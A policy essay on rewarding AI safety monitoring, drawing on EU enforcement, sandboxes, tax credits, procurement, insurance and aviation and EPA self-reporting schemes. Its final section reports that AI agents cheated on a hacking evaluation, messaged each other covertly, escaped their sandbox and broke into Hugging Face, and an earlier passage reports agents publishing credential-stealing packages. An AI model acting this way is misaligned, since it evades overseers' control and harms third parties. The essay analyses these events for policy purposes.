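The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the supervision before that date as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents developers in dealings with the office, so this is a view from the companies' side.

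Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators, and how developers monitor models after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. A company that fails to answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

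Virkkunen added that some developers received no safety questions because officials had already been in close dialogue with them. This is the best evidence so far that openness earns lighter treatment. But she credited the dialogue, and signing the code did not guarantee the same treatment. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed it and still received requests after their models broke into other organisations' systems. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

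The Commission's language also became harsher. In September a spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how each company had changed its risk assessments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk (2026)) summarises these questions and an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament called on the Commission to follow them with model evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The letter suggests that the Commission had not yet gone beyond asking questions.

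If developers doubt that they will be fined, the promise of smaller fines gives them almost no reason to sign. Draft EU rules would help a little by giving officials more time to impose fines. Each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### When a regulator looks less closely

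Lighter supervision can also weaken the incentive to do the safety work it is meant to reward. Suppose a test for dangerous abilities costs €5 million, and a developer caught skipping it would pay a €100 million fine. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the expected fine is €10 million and the developer runs the test. If signing the code reduces that chance to 4%, the expected fine falls to €4 million, and a developer concerned only with money would sign and skip the test.

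The discount on fines should not make this worse, because it rewards only commitments that the developer has carried out. The danger comes from fewer checks. A regulator can avoid it by cutting signers' paperwork while still checking a random sample of what they submit. The code's test samples and outside evaluators make such checks possible, and the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

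Staffing may be the tighter limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The open letter objected that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. An office this small is strongly tempted to trust signers because it lacks the time to check their claims.

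Trust can be misplaced even when a developer has signed voluntary commitments. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials, and OpenAI did not report the incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* suggests that uncertainty about which incidents count may partly explain this. If so, clearer definitions would improve reporting more than extra goodwill would.

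### Sandboxes

A sandbox offers a larger reward because it lets a company do something that the ordinary rules would forbid or make risky. To apply, the company describes its product, the likely benefits and dangers, and its plan to limit harm. Officials waive or soften particular rules for a fixed period, and the company reports its results. Officials can then decide whether those rules need to change.

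In 2024 Utah created an AI policy office that can sign such agreements. An applicant must have an effective plan to monitor and reduce risks, and must limit the scale of its test. In return it can get time to correct violations, smaller fines or other relief. The relief lasts 12 months and can be extended once. ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health chatbot for teenagers, signed the first agreement. In January 2026 the state announced another with Doctronic, whose system renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors first had to review 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

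Under that condition, regulators learn how the system performs on real patients while a doctor can still correct it, which they could not learn from a model card. But Utah had announced only a handful of agreements by early 2026. Officials negotiate each one separately, which makes participation expensive for both sides, as it was in the EPA's Performance Track.

The Texas law described earlier also created a sandbox, where participants can test AI systems for up to 36 months. They must report quarterly on how their system performs, how they are reducing its risks and what users think of it. The attorney general cannot prosecute them for breaking a rule that the state has waived, though the law's bans on harmful uses still apply. The reports go to a state department, which must protect trade secrets, so the public may learn little from them.

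In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply to the White House science office for two-year, renewable waivers of federal regulations. Applicants would have to describe the foreseeable risks and their plans for reducing them. They would also have 72 hours to report incidents that harmed people's health or caused economic damage. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the bill, which Congress has not passed, would exempt companies from rules that protect the public.

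The EU's AI Act provides for national sandboxes too. A developer that follows the agreed plan and officials' guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but stays liable for any damage it causes. At the end, officials write a report that the developer can use as evidence of compliance, but they may publish it only if the developer agrees. This again favours informing the regulator over the public.

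Joining a regulatory sandbox may bring developers benefits beyond regulatory relief. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, by Cornelli and colleagues, reports that British financial start-ups raised about 15% more capital after entering their regulator's sandbox, possibly because investors treated admission as a sign of quality. This finding is only about funding, though, and a sandbox could attract investors without making customers safer.

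Sandboxes also attract an unrepresentative set of products. A company applies when a rule restricts its product, so officials learn most about systems that are not yet in general use. Doctronic had a reason to approach Utah because laws on medical practice restrict who may renew a prescription. The CV vendor has no such reason to apply in Texas, where it can sell its tool without permission. When Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, it reduced what a sandbox there could offer such a vendor.

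Europe has postponed its stricter rules for recruitment tools until 2 December 2027, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Until that date approaches, a European regulator can offer the CV vendor advice and some help preparing, but very little relief from supervision or fines.

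## Can tax credits, public purchasing or insurance pay for safety work?

A regulator can offer lighter supervision only to companies it already supervises, but financial incentives can apply to others too. A government can give developers tax credits for safety work or, when it buys software, favour those that publish risk assessments. Insurers can charge less to developers that monitor their products.

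The market already pays for some safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that rents one language model to several competing firms. The firms lose money when the model misbehaves, and both they and the provider can pay for training that makes this rarer. Training by the provider helps every firm, but the provider has to bargain with each of them over the fee, so it may collect only part of what the training is worth. Suppose extra training would save ten CV vendors $1 million each and cost the frontier developer $6 million. If bargaining would give the developer only half the savings, or $5 million, it would lose money on the training and not do it, although the industry as a whole would have gained $4 million. A subsidy of a little over $1 million would make the training profitable for the developer.

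Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes and counts only the accident costs that fall on companies, such as fines and damaged reputations. Because it omits costs to other people, such as a rejected job applicant's lost wages, it understates the case for public funding.

### Tax credits for safety research

A tax credit reduces the tax a company owes by a share of what it spends on an approved activity. American companies can already claim one for research, at a rate of 20%, or 14% under an alternative method, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026). Research that makes models more powerful can qualify as easily as research that makes them safer, so the credit does little to shift money toward safety.

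In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a separate tax credit for safety research. They estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety. They cite as a precedent the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a tax credit for testing treatments for rare diseases. These companies had plenty of money but spent it on common diseases, where sales were larger. Arbel writes that the credit changed how companies spent additional money, and that hundreds of orphan drugs were approved in the following decades. The largest AI developers could similarly afford more safety research but earn more from other projects.

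The comparison is weaker because nobody has an agreed test of whether a safety project succeeded, whereas officials can count the patients with a disease and a regulator decides whether a drug works. The Act also gave the maker of an approved drug seven years of exclusive sales, so the tax credit cannot explain all the approvals. A developer that publishes a better way to detect faults gets no such monopoly, and its rivals can copy the method. Arbel suggests using patents to reward such work, while requiring inventors to license safety techniques to everyone at modest rates.

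*AI Security Tax Incentive*, a March 2025 memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposed a 25% tax credit for investment in eight areas of research, including security, bias and privacy. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings and maintain a public safety framework. The group pressed Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package (Axios, *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation*, 2025), but Congress passed the package without it.

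### What a credit would buy

Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on monitoring and could add five projects that cost $1 million each. The government offers a 20% tax credit on spending above last year's level, so each project would cost the developer $800,000.

| Project | Yearly value to the developer | Goes ahead without the credit? | Goes ahead with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic alerts for misuse | $1,100,000 | Yes | Yes |
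| Weekly checks for bias | $950,000 | No | Yes |
| Staff to investigate complaints | $850,000 | No | Yes |
| Yearly tests by outsiders | $700,000 | No | No |
| Public log of incidents | $300,000 | No | No |

The credit costs the government $600,000 and leads to two projects that would not otherwise have happened. A third of the money goes to the alerts, which the developer would have paid for anyway. If the credit covered all monitoring spending, it would cost the government $2.6 million and lead to the same two projects, with $2.2 million going to work the developer would have done without it.

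Neither version produces the public log. A modest tax credit changes decisions only about projects that already nearly pay for themselves, and openness often doesn't.

The 2025 memo is closer to the more wasteful version. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* illustrates the memo's proposal with a company that invests $40 million in qualifying research. The 25% rate applies to the full amount, giving $10 million in relief. If the company had spent $39.9 million the year before, spending an extra $100,000 would have secured all of that relief. In this example, the $10 million is income on which the company pays no tax, so at the federal corporate rate of 21% it saves only $2.1 million, or about 5% of what it spent.

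The CV vendor would probably ignore a credit of this size. It needed a reward of at least $140,000 to publish an assessment that cost $150,000, and even a true 25% credit would be worth only $37,500. If the vendor made no profit, it would have no tax bill to reduce, though Haykel suggests that loss-making developers could receive the credit as a payment or sell it. Both proposals also focus on research, so the daily work of reading logs and answering complaints might not qualify.

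### Telling safety work from capability work

Arbel concedes that tax officials would struggle to distinguish safety research from work that makes a model more capable. Scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable overall. For example, if a vendor teaches its CV-screening tool to read unusual CVs correctly, the tool rejects fewer qualified people and also becomes easier to sell.

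Arbel replies that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so it would make no economic sense for them to design elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy towards it, especially as exposure would hurt their reputations. But Arbel overlooks a simpler form of abuse, in which a developer relabels work it already does. If it spends $200 million a year on making its models more reliable and starts calling this safety research, a 20% credit would earn it $40 million in the first year. American tax returns are confidential, so the public would probably never find out.

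The proposal therefore includes attestation, in which somebody formally vouches for a company's claims, and audits to check them. Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), an early draft, would have the tax authority demand detailed records of safety work and compare them with the industry's emerging benchmarks. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, notes that tax officials may lack the expertise for this. To address this, the draft proposes starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refining them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour capability work.

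That is reasonable, but broad categories also make it easier for companies to relabel other work as safety work. A narrower credit, such as one covering only payments to outside testers and auditors, would be harder to abuse. Officials could check the invoices, but these wouldn't show whether the testers were thorough or whether the developer fixed the problems they found. The memo's requirement to publish findings would also help, because other researchers could judge whether a paper had anything to do with safety.

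Narotzki also describes a penalty in the draft that would require a developer to repay its tax benefits if its system later caused a serious safety failure. This would discourage frivolous claims but also make the credit worth less to developers unsure how safe their products are.

### A credit for the buyer

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would also give tax relief to customers who choose certified systems. Arbel imagines a 10% credit on each token, the unit of text for which providers usually charge. The proposal follows the American tax credit for energy-efficient products, which led Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers to redesign goods for the American market. A buyer's credit could similarly influence foreign AI developers, over whom American regulators have little direct power.

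This could do more for the CV vendor than a research credit. If 100 employers each pay it $20,000 a year, a 10% credit would save them a total of $200,000. The vendor could capture some of that by raising its prices, and would need to capture 70% to reach $140,000.

The credit depends on a certificate that reliably identifies safer systems. A laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, but tests are still crude for the properties Arbel wants AI certificates to cover, such as resistance to manipulation and whether people can understand the model's reasoning. He suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. Until the tests improved, the government would be paying customers to buy systems that might be no safer than the alternatives.

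### Public contracts

A government that buys AI can reject bids from vendors that do not publish an assessment, or give extra points to those that do. Suppose a city wants recruitment software, and the winning vendor will make $1 million in profit. If publishing raises the CV-screening vendor's chance of winning from 20% to 35%, it adds $150,000 to its expected profit, slightly more than the vendor needed to make publishing worthwhile. Publication remains voluntary under either rule, because vendors can choose to sell only to private employers, and those with the most to hide are the most likely to do so.

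Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give firms that lead on safety priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, and access to government data for safety research.

Federal agencies already have to request some documents when they buy large language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, requires them to ask for the developer's acceptable use policy, a card describing the model, system or data, user guides, and a way for users to report outputs that break the memo's principles. They must also ask about language models inside other software, so an agency buying the CV tool would have to ask about the model the vendor rents. Vought acknowledges that the answers will depend on how much the original developer cooperates.

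The memo carries out a presidential order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", so its purpose is narrower than reducing risk in general. Its two principles are truthfulness and ideological neutrality. An agency can request more than the basic documents, such as tests of political bias, but its questions should concern those principles. The memo doesn't tell agencies to ask whether a model could help someone make a weapon, though the cards often summarise a model's known risks and the measures taken against them.

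A footnote in the memo allows agencies to use the disclosures to compare bids if they announce this in advance. Vendors with better assessments could then win more contracts, but agencies do not have to use the disclosures this way. The memo does not require vendors to publish the documents they send to agencies. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

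The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other agencies, has gone further on monitoring with a new contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors must notify the government within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, makes its outputs more biased or degrades its performance. The government can also run its own automated safety tests and suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

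The government's right to test a model matters most, because officials can check the model without relying on the contractor's account. Contractors notify the government when a safeguard is gone, but other customers may never find out.

A government can also use its purchasing power against safeguards. In early 2026 federal agencies were told to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over the company's limits on how the models could be used. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls this a "very public breakup" and notes that the GSA released the first draft of its AI clause soon afterwards. Other developers could reasonably conclude that a strict acceptable-use policy may lose them federal business.

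California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued his own purchasing order on 30 March, the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). It requires the state's information security chief to review new federal decisions to label a company a supply chain risk. If the label is improper, state departments get guidance on how to keep buying from that company. The order also gave two state departments until 28 July to recommend certifications in which bidders would vouch for and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. Such certifications would make the CV vendor explain what it does about age bias, but the state would have to take the vendor's word for it unless somebody checked. GovTech's *CDT, DGS to Begin Requiring Vendors to Report Generative AI* describes a separate form on which California bidders must also declare any generative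 AI in their products.

### Insurance

An insurer that pays for a company's accidents has its own reason to find out how careful the company is. Suppose the CV vendor has a 2% chance each year of losing a $5 million discrimination case. The expected loss is $100,000, and an insurer that adds 30% for its costs and profit would charge $130,000. If regular bias checks halve the risk, the insurer can charge $65,000. The vendor would gain if the checks cost less than the $65,000 a year it saves.

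An insurance discount can pay for safety checks only if the insurer can verify that the vendor runs them. If the insurer charges every vendor the same premium, an insured vendor saves money by dropping the checks. The insurer would need monthly test results or the right to inspect the vendor's logs, and it would have no reason to publish what it found. The discount also depends on the vendor expecting to pay when its tool does harm. A legal shield against lawsuits would remove most of the risk being insured, and therefore most of the discount.

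*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) points to insurance against cyberattacks as a precedent. Insurers in that young market charge less to companies with good security and refuse some with poor security. The paper also describes owners of commercial buildings who installed new roofs to negotiate better rates. An inspector can see a new roof, which changes little for years, but a developer can change a model overnight, so an insurer that rewards monitoring would have to keep checking after it sold the policy.

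Companies may already have some cover for AI under older kinds of policy, including those for professional mistakes, cyberattacks and employment claims. Some insurers also sell specialist policies. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began to sell policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when a tool performs worse than it did when assessed. Such a policy cannot work unless someone measures how the tool performs in use. Other insurers have moved to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. A company with such an exclusion must pay for its own AI accidents, which gives it a reason to be careful, but it has no insurer to check or reward its monitoring.

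Insurers usually set prices from past claims, which are of little help with rare disasters. For the model described earlier, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 billion disaster, a fair annual premium would be $2 million before the insurer's costs. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the fair premium would be $200,000. Ten years without a disaster would not show which figure was right, because that outcome has a 99% probability in the first case and 99.9% in the second. The insurer also could not tell from its claims whether a developer's monitoring had halved the risk, so any discount for monitoring would rest on expert opinion.

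Many customers may also suffer losses at once. If an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, and their accidents are unrelated, it can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. If all of them rent the same model and the risk comes from a fault in that model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer. Tomei and colleagues identify shared models as one obstacle to insuring AI. Another is that the usual measures of fairness often don't match the legal standard, so a vendor could pass its bias tests and still lose in court.

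Insurers could pass the largest losses to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors earn interest on these bonds but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bond pays the insurer when an event meets a set trigger, such as an outage of a certain length, but Tomei and colleagues warn that the trigger may not match the actual losses. A catastrophe bond would help an insurer survive a disaster, but it would give a developer no reason to monitor its models unless the investors or the insurer made monitoring a condition.

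### Awards and public rankings

A government short of money could reward safety work with prestige. Arbel proposes a "Presidential Frontier AI Safety Medal" for perhaps three organisations a year, which would have to publish some of their safety practices or tools in return. An independent body would also publicly rank developers by how early they solved recognised safety problems. AI researchers already compete on rankings, and laboratories advertise their positions when they recruit.

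Arbel argues that prestige is harder to game than a tax credit, because a laboratory cannot consistently fake the technical achievement needed to lead a public ranking. This is plausible for a medal that rewards a published method, since other researchers can try the method, but much less convincing for rankings. In April 2025 Meta reached second place on LMArena, a popular chatbot ranking, with a version of Llama 4 that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. Companies can also look good by recording less, and OSHA's workplace programme created a similar incentive to record fewer injuries. A ranking body could make gaming harder by changing its tests often, keeping them secret and testing the product that customers use.

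## How can a regulator reward monitoring when it uncovers a developer's own faults?

A developer that monitors its systems carefully finds more faults than one that hardly looks, so its record appears worse. Suppose two vendors each screen a million CVs a year, and each vendor's tool makes 50 serious errors. The careful vendor catches 40 and the careless one catches 5. The careful vendor's tool would look eight times as dangerous to anyone counting reported incidents, and a reward for having few of them would go to the careless vendor.

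Fear of fines and lawsuits adds to the problem. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, a study of environmental audits, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) set out the usual argument that this fear deters firms from checking themselves, although they can do it more cheaply and effectively than regulators. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect AI companies that share information voluntarily to face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

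### What a firm should pay when it reports itself

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) describes a model in which a firm that reports its own violation pays a reduced fine, equal to the penalty it would expect if it stayed silent. If the full fine is $1 million and the regulator catches 10% of violators, a silent firm expects to pay $100,000, so the regulator can charge $100,000, or slightly less, to a firm that comes forward.

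This discount doesn't make breaking the law more attractive. Suppose a vendor could save $60,000 by skipping a bias check that the law requires. It expects to pay about $100,000 whether it confesses or not, so it would lose money by skipping the check. If confessing carried no penalty, the vendor could skip the check, report itself and keep the $60,000.

Kaplow and Shavell identify two gains from such a scheme. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to detect firms that report themselves, and those firms exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one. But the regulator still has to inspect firms that stay silent. If the chance of being caught fell to 1%, staying silent would cost a firm only $10,000 on average, and no firm would pay $100,000 to report itself.

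The example assumes that the vendor already knows about its violation, but an AI vendor often has to pay for testing to find out. Suppose the vendor thinks there is a 50% chance that its tool has an unlawful fault, and a test that would settle the question costs $20,000. If it doesn't test, its expected fine is 0.5 × 0.1 × $1 million = $50,000. If it tests and reports any fault, it expects to pay 0.5 × $100,000 + $20,000 = $70,000. Leaving aside the harm to applicants, the vendor is better off not testing.

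The regulator could cut the fine for reporting to below $60,000, which would make the test worthwhile but give the vendor less reason to avoid the fault. Or it could keep the $100,000 charge and raise the fine for firms that never looked. If that fine were $2 million, a vendor that didn't test would expect to pay $100,000, so it would choose the test. This preserves the deterrent, but the regulator has to know which firms looked properly.

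### Pilots who report their own mistakes

American aviation has a long-running scheme that rewards people for reporting their own mistakes. It grew out of the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which showed that people in aviation were not sharing safety information, according to the pilots' association AOPA. Since 1976 the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has taken confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. The space agency NASA runs it, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences.

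Suppose a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude, notices the mistake and sends NASA a report. The FAA will not use that report against her unless it concerns a crime or an accident, as the FAA (2021) explains in its circular on the system. If the FAA learns of the mistake from another source, such as radar records, it can still open a case. It may then find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions, which CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* reproduces:

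- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

If a report falls outside the promise of confidentiality, NASA passes it on with the sender's name attached, so the system does not protect smugglers. The system's analysts include retired controllers and mechanics as well as pilots.

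The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, according to Plane & Pilot's *The NASA Report*, and the FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. This shows that pilots trust the system, but not how many accidents it has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about one hazard may mean only that more pilots have started reporting it.

An AI regulator could copy aviation's separation between the body that collects reports and the body that punishes. An engineer could then report a problem to people with no power to fine anyone. But removing names from reports would protect a frontier developer less than it protects a pilot, because there are so few of these companies that a description of the incident might identify the one involved. A developer also has to pay for monitoring to find its faults, whereas a pilot usually discovers her mistakes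 while flying.

The FAA has a separate programme for companies, and its terms are closer to what a developer would need. Under the FAA (2009) circular, the agency forgoes a civil penalty when an airline or manufacturer detects its own violation, promptly discloses it and corrects it. The agency reasons that penalties exist to promote compliance, and that incentives can do this too.

### Factories that report their own violations

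The EPA has offered companies a similar bargain since 1995 under its Audit Policy. Its civil penalties generally have two parts. One reflects how serious the violation was, and the other takes back what the company saved by breaking the law. A company that meets nine conditions pays none of the first part, though the agency may still collect the second. The EPA sets these conditions:

1. The company found the violation through an audit or a system for managing compliance.
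2. It did not find the violation through monitoring that the law already required.
3. It told the EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery.
4. It did so before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway.
5. It corrected the problem, usually within 60 days.
6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that site in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's sites in the past five.
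8. The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or a settlement.
9. The company cooperated.

A company that found the violation by chance but meets the other conditions gets a 75% reduction in the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness. The EPA also does not recommend criminal prosecution of qualifying companies and promises not to routinely request audit reports to start investigations.

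Suppose a plant saved $40,000 by neglecting a filter, and the EPA would add $200,000 for the seriousness of the violation. If inspectors catch the plant, it pays $240,000. If the plant finds the problem in an audit and meets every condition, it pays at most $40,000. If an employee finds the problem by chance instead, the plant pays up to $90,000.

If the chance of being caught is 10%, staying silent costs the plant only $24,000 on average, and confessing would be cheaper only if that chance were above one in six. If the plant instead saved $500 by not filing a form, and the additional penalty is $20,000, silence costs $2,050 on average at the same 10% chance, while confession costs $500. The policy therefore encourages plants to confess paperwork failures more than expensive pollution.

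The evidence fits this calculation. In the working-paper version of their study, Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002) compared violations companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found by its usual methods. The typical disclosed violation was relatively minor and more likely to concern reporting than emissions. Companies may have hidden the serious violations, or their audits may have been better at finding reporting violations.

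Nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures under the policy between 1995 and 2020, according to an EPA count quoted by EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication. The agency refused relief because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. In the 2025 fiscal year it received 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities, according to the EPA (2026).

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. In an earlier version of the paper, they found strong evidence of this only among facilities with clean records, and no such evidence among those with a history of problems. A regulator should therefore be slow to reduce its inspections of a company with a poor record just because it has disclosed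 a violation.

The discount also loses value if the agency stops suing. The Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, counted 16 civil lawsuits in 2025, the first year of Trump's second term, compared with 67 in Biden's first year and 86 in the first year of Trump's earlier term. The EPA says it concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal 2025, the most in nine years. That figure includes cases the agency handles without going to court, so both counts can be right. A company with a large violation to hide would probably care more about the number of lawsuits.

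If an AI regulator copied the EPA's policy, Condition 2 would deny developers a discount for faults found through monitoring that the law required. That is reasonable when an inspector can easily check whether a factory took its required samples. It is riskier when a developer can meet a vague monitoring duty with a weak monitor, because the developer then has no discount to gain from finding faults. An AI regulator might do better to offer some discount for faults found through required monitoring, at least until it can judge the quality of that monitoring.

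### What governments could ask developers to count

A regulator could also request data that put a developer's incidents in context. Stein and colleagues list examples, along with the drawbacks of each:

| Data | What officials could learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and volume of requests | How widely people use the system | The figures are coarse, and a survey may be enough |
| Requests by industry or region | Whether a critical sector relies too heavily on one system | Competitors could spot gaps in the market |
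| Minutes of downtime | How much harm outages might cause | Competition already pushes companies to limit downtime |
| Purpose of requests, such as CV screening | Which uses need attention first | Competitors could spot gaps in the market |
| Use of tools such as web browsers | How far the system can act on its own | The choice of tools may be proprietary |
| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Whether the system flatters users, makes them dependent or evades its safeguards | Privacy, and people who agree to share may not be typical |
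| Refused requests and closed accounts | How much misuse occurs and whether safeguards work | Companies may detect less, and attackers may learn from the figures |
| Incident reports | How to stop failures from recurring | Compliance costs, and incidents are hard to define |

Total volume is among the least sensitive items and one of the most useful. If one vendor reports 40 incidents in 4 million CVs and another reports 5 in 100,000, the second has five times the rate of the first. Without the volumes, the first would look worse. But a regulator cannot use volume to tell apart the careful and careless vendors at the start of this section, because both screened a million CVs. The regulator also needs to know what share of its errors each vendor catches.

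Chat logs are the most revealing data and the hardest to justify collecting. Stein and colleagues suggest obtaining users' consent, automating most of the analysis and letting as few staff as possible read the logs. Consent is complicated for the CV tool, because the employer is the user but the private details belong to applicants. A government could instead ask for aggregated data, like the data Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives from payment companies.

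Confidentiality would help protect trade secrets, but Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety where governments have offered full confidentiality for monitoring of products already on sale. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a company's breakdown by industry private while publishing its incident rate and the total volume used to calculate it.

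### Adverse-event reporting

Medicine regulators have long collected reports of adverse events, meaning harm from products already in use. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a similar system for AI. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the rules of 11 such systems, covering drugs, vaccines, aircraft, cars and computer security.

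Gailmard and colleagues propose requiring the main developers to report a narrow set of severe events, such as security breaches, failures that threaten safety and malicious behaviour by a model. Developers, businesses and members of the public could report lesser harms voluntarily. The American drug regulator similarly requires reports from manufacturers and accepts voluntary ones from doctors and patients. The proposal would start with few compulsory categories, because officials could miss serious reports among many trivial ones, and add more as officials learned what to ask for.

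A safe harbour would protect companies from punitive enforcement if they reported promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent or guilty of misconduct. Companies that took part could also receive benefits such as technical help or figures comparing them with the rest of the industry. Existing agencies would handle the reports where they could, so a report about a faulty AI medical device would go to the drug and device regulator.

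Companies have less room for judgement when they report actual events than when they assess risks, because an event either happened or it didn't. But Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that reporting works only if people can recognise a reportable event, and that it is hard to judge the size of a risk from reports without usage data. Everyone involved in a car crash knows it happened, but a job applicant who receives a polite rejection email may not know that an AI system wrongly rejected them.

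The CV vendor would probably fall into the voluntary part of the scheme. Gailmard and colleagues concede that their narrow starting list favours more speculative dangers, but say existing harms such as bias are no less important. If a faulty update ranked every applicant with a career break last, the vendor could report it in exchange for protection or quietly fix it. It would report the fault only if it thought somebody else might find out.

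### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that the models did so to cheat on an evaluation of their hacking skills. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that the evaluation would measure the models' full abilities.

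OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of the incident. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a message for other agents in a shared system. By late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who later handled the security response did not learn how significant this was. Agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected its models to the attack the next day.

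On 21 July OpenAI notified Hugging Face and told the public. It also informed the maker of the software the models had exploited, and said it would notify the owners of other services where the models had used accounts, according to the first announcement by OpenAI (2026) and its later updates. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. On 26 August OpenAI published a full technical report.

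OpenAI chose to do most of this. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a California emergency official, told a hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's law on frontier AI. Arnold and Llerena write that the laws of California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same four ways. Three of the definitions require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They thought it unclear whether this incident qualified. Even a compulsory report would have gone only to officials, because California exempts these reports from its public records law, as the text on CounselStack shows.

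OpenAI also chose what outsiders could examine. It gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research access for an independent study of the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. The study therefore left out the sighting in late May and the question of why nobody acted on it.

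The company got little reward for its openness. California's attorney general announced an investigation, and members of Congress demanded records. KQED noted that other developers' silence did not mean they had avoided similar incidents. A developer that never looked for such problems would not have been investigated, because it would have had nothing to announce.

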